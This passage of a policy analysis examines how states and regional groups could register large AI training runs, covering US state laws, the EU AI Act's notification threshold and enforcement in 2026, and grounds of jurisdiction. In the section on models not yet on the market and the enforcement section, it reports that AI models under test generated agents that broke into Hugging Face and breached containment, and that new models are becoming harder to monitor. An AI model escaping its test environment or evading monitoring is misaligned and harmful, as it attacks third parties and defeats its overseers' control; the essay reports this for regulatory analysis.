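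A state can make its law more compatible with others without negotiating. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes provisions in all three laws that let developers meet certain state duties by following a federal standard, if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent. Similarly, country B could accept entries in country A's register if A collected the same information, and stop accepting them if A's standards fell. A would not have to accept B's entries in return, as it would under a mutual recognition agreement.

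However, independent laws are easier to displace. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. Six months later, the Los Angeles Times article *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) found no sign that the White House had sued a state or withheld money from one over its AI law. States kept legislating, though perhaps less eagerly. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 29 states with new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. He thinks federal pressure may have contributed to the drop, but some legislatures were still in session, and the states that had not passed AI laws did not look obviously different from those that had.

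Congress could go further than the president. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes a draft bill that would write the states' approach to the most advanced models into federal law and override certain state laws on AI development for three years. If the bill passed, rules that states had copied from one another would become the basis for a national rule that binds developers directly. Countries that copied one another's laws would have no legislature above them to enact a common rule, so they would need an agreement to turn similar laws into a lasting commitment.

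The shared threshold will also become harder to maintain as models grow. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in mid-2026. If California raises its threshold to limit how many models it covers, New York and Illinois would not have to follow, and developers could again face thresholds that differ between states.

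## The European Union's duty to notify large models

The AI Act sets out which models developers must notify the European Commission about, and when. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this procedure. The European Commission's *Article 51*, *Article 52* and *Article 91* reproduce the law as of 27 July 2026 and mark no changes to the threshold, the notice or the power to request information. While the amendment was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that its delay of the rules for high-risk systems did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93, which contain the Commission's main powers over model developers.

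### The threshold

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, so the provider of such a model has to show why it should not be in the class. A provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

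The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers granted in the law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object and can extend this by three more. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law in all 27 states. That is much faster than the shipping convention's 18 months, although the Commission also needs time to draft the act and consult national experts.

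The Commission can also designate a model that has not passed 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons. Because several of the criteria depend on a finished model or its users, designation is unlikely to help an authority that wants to supervise training.

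### The two-week clock

A provider must notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notice must include the estimated computation and the method used to estimate it. Providers file the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

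The deadline therefore depends on what the developer knows. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, developers plan large runs and reserve computing resources in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* likewise tells providers to notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

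If the developer of the example run approves its plan 30 days before training starts, it knows at that point that the model will pass the threshold, so its notice is due 16 days before training starts.

A run is more likely to cross the threshold unexpectedly if it was planned to end just below it. Suppose the developer books the same 16,000 chips for 19 days and expects to use 35% of their peak speed, which would total about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips instead run at 40%, and the total passes 10^25 on day 18. If the developer stops on day 19 as planned, at about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, it can lawfully finish training before telling the Commission about the model.

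| Case | When the developer knows | Latest date for the notice | Training at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to pass 10^25 approved in advance | 30 days before the start | 16 days before the start | Not yet begun |
| Plan approved on the first day | Day 0 | Day 14 | 35 days left |
| Unexpected crossing, run stops as planned | Day 18 | Day 32 | Finished 13 days earlier |
| Unexpected crossing, run extended to 49 days | Day 18 | Day 32 | 17 days left |

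These deadlines are outer limits. A developer that learns on day 18 that it has crossed the threshold, and waits until day 32 without a reason, has not notified without delay. Developers have an incentive to keep their plans vague, because the notification period can start when they learn that a run will cross the threshold. But for a run of 49 days on 16,000 chips, the contracts and budgets would make it hard for a developer to claim it didn't know.

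A provider may argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission looks for evidence of the model's capabilities under its guidelines. A provider that notifies before training has no model to test, so it would have to forecast those capabilities from smaller models. The Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support, but Article 52 sets no deadline for its decision. The presumption stands in the meantime, so a careful provider would carry out the additional duties while waiting.

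The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 does not require the list to give the amount of computation or the place or dates of training, so a reader could learn from the list that a model exists but not that a training run is under way.

Companies that modify someone else's model can become providers too. The European Commission's guidelines limit this to significant modifications, defined as those that use more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. For the example model, the threshold is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Few companies will use that much computation on a modification, although post-training that uses far less can raise a model's capabilities considerably.

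### Duties after the notice

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk class, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The rules already cover models released since 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

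For models in the systemic-risk class, Article 55 adds four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU that may come from the model's development, release or use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
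- It must protect the model and the hardware that holds it against attack.

Article 55 does not specify which tests are sufficient or how many days a provider has to report an incident. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission released on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. The code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

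A company that signs that chapter writes a framework describing how it will manage risk. The framework is due within four weeks of the notice to the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. If the developer of the example run gave notice 16 days before training, it would need a framework by day 12. If it gave notice on day 32, it could submit the framework as late as day 60, eleven days after the 49-day run ended.

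Signatories then examine at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control over the model, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. They carry out lighter tests at set points during development and fuller ones before release, normally with help from outside evaluators. They also send the AI Office a report on the model. Under the code, they have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

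Signatories promise to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, but each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk in advance. The AI Office can question that standard and ask for changes, but the company does not have to wait for the Office's answer before releasing the model.

A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 55. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, it must follow a European standard or show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

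### What the Commission can do

The European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its preferred first step. If those discussions are not enough, it can use Article 91 to request documents and other information. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what the provider has to supply and by when, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make a request on its behalf.

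Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or by other means. According to a recital reproduced by SpringLex, independent experts may do the testing on its behalf. Mondaq reports that the AI Office may also inspect premises and interview people, but only for certain AI systems, meaning finished products that contain a model. Articles 91 to 93 include no similar right to enter the data centre where a developer trains a model.

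*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, together with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

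Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, including the duty to notify. It can also fine a provider that withholds access to a model or ignores a measure under Article 93. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that refusing an information request is by itself enough for a fine. Companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

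The EU therefore has a notification system. A developer needs no permission to train, and the law imposes no waiting period after the notice. If the AI Office never responds, the developer can finish the run and release the model. The Commission compiles the published list, which resembles a register, but a model's absence from it does not by itself make training or selling the model unlawful.

The power to keep a model off the market gives the Commission some of the influence of a licensing authority. Unlike a licensing authority, however, the Commission has to act against a particular model, and the provider is free to continue until it does. Article 93 also contains no express power to stop a training run. If the AI Office became alarmed on day 18 of the example run, it could demand information and warn the developer that it might restrict the finished model. A company with many European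 customers would probably take that warning seriously, but one that meant to use the model only in its own laboratory outside the EU would have much less reason to.

### Models that are not yet on the market

The incidents of summer 2026 raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model before its release. In July, two OpenAI models under test generated more than 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. According to the Italian news site Punto Informatico, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the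 official said had happened with Hugging Face.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI-governance professionals, sets out the basis for the narrower reading. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Article 2(8) excludes the same activities from the entire Act.

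The definition of a provider also supports the narrower reading. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by developing it and placing it on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 applies the Act to providers who place such models on the EU market. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, the intrusion may be serious, but the agent's developer has not supplied a model to a customer. On this reading, laws on hacking and negligence would cover the break-in, and the AI Act would apply from release.

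Parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with the view that it applies only once a model is released. Article 52 requires notice once it becomes known that a model will meet the condition, which usually happens before training ends. If the Act excluded every unreleased model, that wording would have almost no purpose. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use.

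The guidelines also support early coverage. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, as PPC Land and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* both discuss. Later development by the same provider, before or after release, belongs to the same model. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts and cannot remove an exclusion in the Act.

It is also disputed whether the Act covers a model that a developer gives to its own engineers but does not sell. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) discusses a recital that treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a product that is on the market. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but this exception does not extend to systemic-risk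 models. The Commission can therefore argue that the Act covers the most capable models even when they are used only internally. Opponents can reply that a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to collect reliable data. An agent's accidental escape onto the internet fits that definition poorly, even though the agent is then operating in the real world.

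The case for early coverage is strongest for the notice, because early notice follows from the wording of Article 52 and requires little work from a developer that is still training a model for sale. The official's statement is harder to defend. It would make the Act apply once harm reached the EU market, whereas Article 2 refers to placing a model on that market. A developer would also learn only after a model escaped that it should have been following the rules on risk and security, when most of those rules would be of little use.

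The Commission may not need to argue that an escape amounts to a release. If the escaped model came from the same pre-training run as one already on sale in the EU, the guidelines would treat the two as a single model, and the duties would already apply. The Commission could also examine how the company assessed the risks of developing its models. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports a similar suggestion from Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. Either argument would give the Court of Justice a narrower question to decide.

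The EU's difficulty arises because it put a duty that starts during training into a law about products on a market. Another regional group could avoid this by attaching the duty to the training run itself. Its agreement could require developers to register any run above the threshold before it starts, whether or not they intend to sell the model, and state that research exemptions do not apply to registration. The remaining duties, such as giving information to customers, could still begin at release.

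### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but this cannot be the date of the first requests because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

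Borak counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq, these were companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The office asked them about copyright and the missing summaries. It sent separate questions to developers of some of the most advanced models, covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Arab48 instead reports that the replies of more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, concerned safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more accurate, and it suggests that most of these letters had little to do with large training runs.

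Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request. But Article 91, which governs requests to model providers, says that the provider "shall supply" the information, so the title is a poor guide to the risk of not answering. Mätzler also notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could help the office discover a model that a provider failed to notify it about, especially if an employee knows how much computation the run used.

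The Commission then turned to the break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, called a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. According to Punto Informatico, she told the panel about incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. Shortly afterwards, she told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that these requests concerned the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

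It is unclear whether the AI Office sent a separate set of requests in October. Virkkunen's list of subjects matches the August questions, so she may have been describing those. But Newsit, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission contacted the two companies in October about the break-ins.

The date of the next requests is more certain. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, 6 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel contributed questions. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites a report that the office also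 asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents under the Act, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. The reporting duty therefore gave the AI Office some information, but not enough to count the incidents or determine which had affected Europe.

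The Commission's spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, though some news accounts call these steps an investigation. Newsit reported that Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. By early December, there were no reports that the Commission had opened proceedings, restricted a model or imposed a fine under these rules.

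The Commission says it has received information from providers since 2025, but accounts of its enforcement do not name any model that a provider has notified, or mention any entry on the list that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish. Confidential filing would explain why the accounts name no notified models, but not why they mention no entries on a public list. Until the list appears, outsiders cannot tell whether every provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has notified the Commission.

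Uuk summarises an open letter from three campaign groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They want the Commission to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their use of computation.

In the first four months, the AI Office showed that it can question developers in several regions soon after gaining the power to do so. This period provides little evidence of whether the threshold and the two-week notice work, because the known requests responded to missing summaries and published incidents, and none arose from a large run that a developer had failed to report.

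### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

The EU's rules can also apply in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein through the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the EU's internal market to them. The European Parliament and Council marked both the AI Act and the 2026 amendment as texts with EEA relevance. This label means that the three states are expected to adopt the law, but it does not make the law apply there.

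Before the AI Act can apply in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, a joint committee of the EU and those three states must add it to the EEA Agreement. Norway and Iceland must then give the regulation effect in national law, while Liechtenstein can apply it without a separate statute. The Act's label, "Text with EEA relevance", does not by itself show that the committee has added it. Norway's government consulted on a draft AI law in 2025.

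The process can be quick. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018 and took effect in the three EEA states that July. Rules that give an EU body power over companies can take much longer. The EU created its financial supervisory authorities in 2010, but the joint committee did not add them to the agreement until 2016, partly because the Norwegian and Icelandic constitutions restrict transferring power to foreign bodies. The states agreed that the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors the three states' compliance with EEA law, would issue binding decisions there, normally based on drafts from the EU authorities.

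The Commission's powers under the AI Act raise the same constitutional question. If the states chose the same solution, the AI Office might examine a Norwegian developer's model while the EFTA Surveillance Authority formally imposed any fine. A Norwegian company that sells its model in Germany already has to comply with the Act, because it places the model on the EU market. But until the Act applies in Norway, a model could remain on sale there even after the Commission had ordered it off the EU market.

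## Which runs a group of states can reach

The EU can apply the AI Act to a Norwegian company that sells its model in Germany because the sale links the company to EU territory. A state needs some such link, called a ground of jurisdiction, before it can apply its law to a training run. The members of a regional agreement have to decide which grounds they will use. If they choose badly, their register could miss all of the world's largest runs and list only smaller ones by local companies.

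### Four grounds of jurisdiction

The location of the training is the simplest basis for jurisdiction. If the chips are in state A, A can apply its law to the run no matter who owns the model, and its officials can enter the building or order the operator to stop.

A state can regulate any developer that offers a model for sale or use in its territory. The AI Act relies mainly on this ground. A state can also regulate what its own companies do elsewhere, based on their nationality, which usually means where they are registered or headquartered. Many states already use nationality as the basis for prosecuting companies that bribe foreign officials.

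The last ground is supply, since a state can attach conditions to the chips or cloud computing that its companies provide to developers abroad. The United States takes this furthest. Its export rules apply to some semiconductor equipment that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*.

A ground for jurisdiction gives a state the right to make a rule, but not always the means to enforce it. If a company from state A trains a model in state E, A can fine the company at home, but its inspectors can't enter the data centre without E's consent. To enforce a rule, a group needs something within its borders that it can act against, such as an office, a data centre, a supplier or paying customers.

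### Five cases

Suppose A, B, C and D have agreed to register every run above 10^25 FLOP, and E has not joined. The table shows which grounds would let the group require registration of the example run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Case | Place of training | Place of sale or use | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| E's company trains in E and sells in A | No | Yes | No |
| E's company trains in A and uses the model only in E | Yes | No | No |
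| E's company splits the run between A, B and E and sells only in E | Yes, for two of the three parts | No | No |
| A's company trains in E and sells only in E | No | No | Yes |
| E's company trains in E and keeps the model for its own staff there | No | No | No |

Supply could reach all five cases, but only if a company in the group makes the chips or rents out the computing power.

When a model is trained outside the group and then sold in state A, A may not hear of the run until the developer starts looking for customers, weeks after training has finished. A's law can still require developers to register a run before training as a condition of selling the model later, which gives a developer that expects to sell in A a reason to register. The law also needs to cover developers that decide to sell in A only after training. Allowing late registration for a modest fee would be more sensible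 than a permanent ban.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has access to 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. If those chips performed like the ones in the example cluster, they could complete the example run in about 22 days. A law based on sales would not cover the run if ByteDance sold the model only in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, since many are available remotely. A state that bases its law on where training takes place should therefore put a duty on the data centre's operator as well as on the developer, which may have no office or staff in the country.

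If the developer divides the example run equally between A, B and E, each country hosts 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A state that counted only the computation on its own soil would miss this run. The law should instead count the whole run wherever it takes place, as the AI Act's threshold does. A and B could also combine what they know. Their two parts add up to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to establish that the run needs an entry even if E refuses to answer questions.

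A rule based on nationality covers a company from A that trains in E, but the company can avoid it by registering a subsidiary in E and giving that subsidiary the contract for the chips. The developer is then legally E's company. A can prevent most of this avoidance by placing the duty on any parent company that controls the developer, though it cannot stop the parent from moving its headquarters out of A.

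The hardest runs to reach are those for models that a foreign company uses only internally. Even in the EU, it is disputed whether the AI Act covers models before release. But a company that keeps one model to itself often sells others, so the group could require every company that sells AI in its member states to register all its runs above the threshold, including those for models it doesn't sell. This would also help with distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a small one, because the developer could otherwise sell the small model in the group without disclosing the large one. Foreign governments would object to such a rule, and they would have a stronger objection to licensing than to registration, because licensing would let the group forbid research in another country.

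Most of these rules do not cover military training runs, whatever basis for jurisdiction they use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the AI Act's exemption for systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes has counterparts across the countries it studied. Governments often handle such systems under unpublished rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule exists.

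### Where the computing power is

The United States has most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of estimates for 2025 and 2026, gives 75% for the United States, 15% for China, less than 5% for the EU and 5% for everyone else. The figures for China may differ because they rest on different data, but both sources show only a small share for other countries.

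Ownership is about as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the US government can regulate much of what happens in their data centres abroad. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University count of AI computing hubs by the nationality of the company that runs them: 87 American, 39 Chinese and six European. China looks stronger in this count than in the estimates of capacity because the count gives small and very large hubs equal weight. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 largest AI data centres, including those under construction, are in China.

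Frontier developers are concentrated in the same two countries, the United States and China. In a chart from August 2026 based on Epoch's database of notable models, the writer Dror Poleg attributes nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models to these two countries. France's Mistral is an exception among European companies, though it is much smaller than its American rivals. The nationality ground is therefore most useful to the two governments least likely to join a regional agreement.

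On these figures, a European agreement that applied only to training on European soil would miss nearly every large run, so it would have to reach most of them through the sale of models in Europe. The EU has a large market but few of the chips, and its position may not improve soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5% in 2031, or 21 gigawatts. Large projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe alone add up to almost 24 gigawatts.

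A Gulf agreement would have the opposite balance, because its members have small populations but plenty of energy and money. American and Emirati companies announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Gulf states would have a claim over runs that foreign companies carry out on their territory, but they depend on the United States for chips. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chips, computing power and minerals, makes access conditional on political alignment, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. The National reports that in November 2026 the United Arab Emirates joined the United States and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. Washington would probably accept a Gulf register that shared entries with it, but a Gulf licence that held up American companies' runs could put the supply of chips at risk.

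African states currently have much less to regulate. Computer Weekly's *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley* reports that Cassava Technologies is deploying 12,000 Nvidia chips across South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Nvidia had previously estimated that the whole continent had roughly 80 of its chips. If all 12,000 matched the chips in the example and worked as one cluster, the example run would take 65 days. If they were divided equally among the five countries, each country's 2,400 chips would need almost eleven months. Members of an African agreement could set up a register cheaply before any large runs take place, but it would have few entries for some years. They would probably gain more from access to information that other regions collect.

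South-East Asia has more at stake, because foreign companies already use its data centres and chips pass through it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An agreement between Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia could require data-centre operators in all three countries to report large customers. Without an agreement, a developer that disliked one country's rules could rent chips in a neighbouring country.

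### Making market access conditional

States with few chips can still set conditions for companies that want to sell to their customers. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers, countries with some international influence but less than the United States or China, make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements. These would include mandatory testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The countries they have in mind include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) made a similar case in February and argued that such countries can also build coalitions without being accused of seeking dominance.

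LaForge and Orr's conditions concern finished models. A group of states could also make registering the training run a condition, but the same argument would have to hold: access to the market must be worth more to developers than compliance costs, members must be able to notice evasion and be willing to exclude a model, and exclusion must hurt members less than it hurts the developer.

#### Is the market worth the cost?

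An invented example illustrates why a small group can impose a register more easily than a licence. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, $10 billion of it from the group, and that registration and testing cost it $50 million. The developer will comply. Now suppose the group demands a licence that delays training by 60 days, and that the new model would have raised the developer's worldwide revenue by a fifth. The delay costs about $1.3 billion, because customers everywhere wait for the model. The developer would still comply, but it might leave if it earned only $1 billion a year from the group.

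Past launches in Europe suggest that most companies eventually decide the market is worth entering. Meta's social network Threads reached the EU in December 2023, five months after its American launch. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025, again about five months late. Both companies blamed or alluded to European rules. Europeans went without the products in the meantime, which is a real drawback of this strategy. The rules concerned data and competition, so these cases are only indirect evidence about duties on training.

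Meta's open models are a less encouraging case. Meta's licence for the image-processing versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU. A company that gives a model away earns little directly from European users, so it has less to lose by excluding them.

#### Would anyone notice evasion?

Officials can easily see whether a well-known company is selling a model in their country. It is harder to stop people from reaching a foreign service through a VPN, downloading a published model, or using a product with the model hidden inside it. The group can tolerate some of this use because it needs to cut off the developer's income, not block every user. Banks, hospitals and government departments are unlikely to buy access in these ways.

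A false statement about the run is harder to notice than an unlawful sale. A developer could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.7 × 10^25 and keep selling. To detect this, the group would need evidence from the data centre, the chips or an employee, and a condition on market access does not produce that evidence by itself.

#### Would members really exclude a model?

Italy showed in 2023 that a single state can get a foreign AI developer to change its service. Its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks, until OpenAI had made changes. But the order applied to only one chatbot, and few businesses depended on it then.

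Governments have been less firm when Washington objected. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August, he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies. A market condition on American AI models would invite the same response. The administration's view of international control had not softened by September 2026. *A global scheme for AI*, in The Irish Times, reports that Trump explained his lack of interest in deeper cooperation with China by saying, "When you’re leading, you don’t open it up to each other."

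The coalition's likely members are also divided. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* describes a patchy response to Mark Carney's call in January for middle powers to act together. Brazil, South Africa and India do not accept Canada as a natural leader, and the countries disagree about how much of the old international order to save. Each member would also be tempted to keep using a model while the others gave it up. The EU has an advantage because the Commission can order a model off the whole EU market without asking 27 governments to act separately, though it too would face political pressure.

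#### Who would be hurt more?

The group's leverage depends on how many developers leave its market. If one company refuses to register its runs and its competitors comply, customers can switch with a small loss of quality or convenience, and the company loses the market to its rivals. If all the leading American developers leave together, they keep their customers at home, but the group's companies lose tools they may have built their work around. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, raised this danger with The Economist in July 2026, asking whether a country's factories would still run if America cut it off.

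Europe briefly experienced this in June. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to Europe, giving the EU's cybersecurity agency and other organisations access to a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Ten days later, without Europe having any say, US export restrictions halted access to two of Anthropic's models. According to Brookings, the restrictions barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

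The Economist recommends that countries build some data centres of their own so that they can fall back on open models. It also argues that large foreign customers gain influence because American developers need their revenue and will lobby against restrictions that reduce their sales. Both would make a market condition more credible, but building enough capacity will take years.

Anton Leicht, a policy writer, rejects the whole approach. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that safety advocates in middle powers should focus on national interests instead of global governance. *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers* summarises his view that attempts to influence AI development from these countries were always unlikely to succeed and are now harmful, because they distract from making the use of AI go well at home.

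He is probably right that such a coalition cannot control how fast American companies develop AI. A condition on sales has a narrower purpose, and it fits his emphasis on domestic use better than he might expect, because a country that buys a powerful model has good reason to ask who trained it and how. The evidence supports asking for a register entry and test results. The case for demanding a veto over training in another country is much weaker, since few members would give up the best models to enforce it.

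### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different design, which puts pressure on governments. An International AI Organization would certify states whose rules and enforcement meet a common standard, rather than certifying companies or individual AI projects. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states.

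Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few states could start by agreeing on minimum standards and a way to check them. One of those standards would require members to adopt the import ban. Each new member would therefore enlarge the market closed to uncertified states, giving other governments more reason to join.

This could solve the hardest case in the table, an internal model that E's company trains in E. A, B, C and D have no territorial claim over that model, but E does. If E wants its companies to keep selling to the group, it has to pass its own law on training runs and enforce it. The group then relies on E's inspectors, who can enter the data centre, and need not apply its own law outside its borders.

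Aviation already works partly in this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *IASA Results Definitions* explains that the agency places the authority overseeing a country's airlines in one of two categories, according to whether it meets international standards. When the agency downgraded Pakistan in 2020 after revelations about faked pilot licences, it effectively stopped all Pakistani airlines from adding flights to the United States, according to Airfreight News' *U.S. FAA faults Pakistan's civil aviation safety standards*. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Air Safety List* (2025) goes further and bans every airline that the Afghan authorities certify, without judging each one separately.

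The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, assesses countries, and publishes lists of those with weak controls. Banks tend to be more cautious about business with listed countries, which usually agree to a plan for improvement. Angola has been working on one since October 2024, and in June 2026 FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the countries under review (FATF, 2026).

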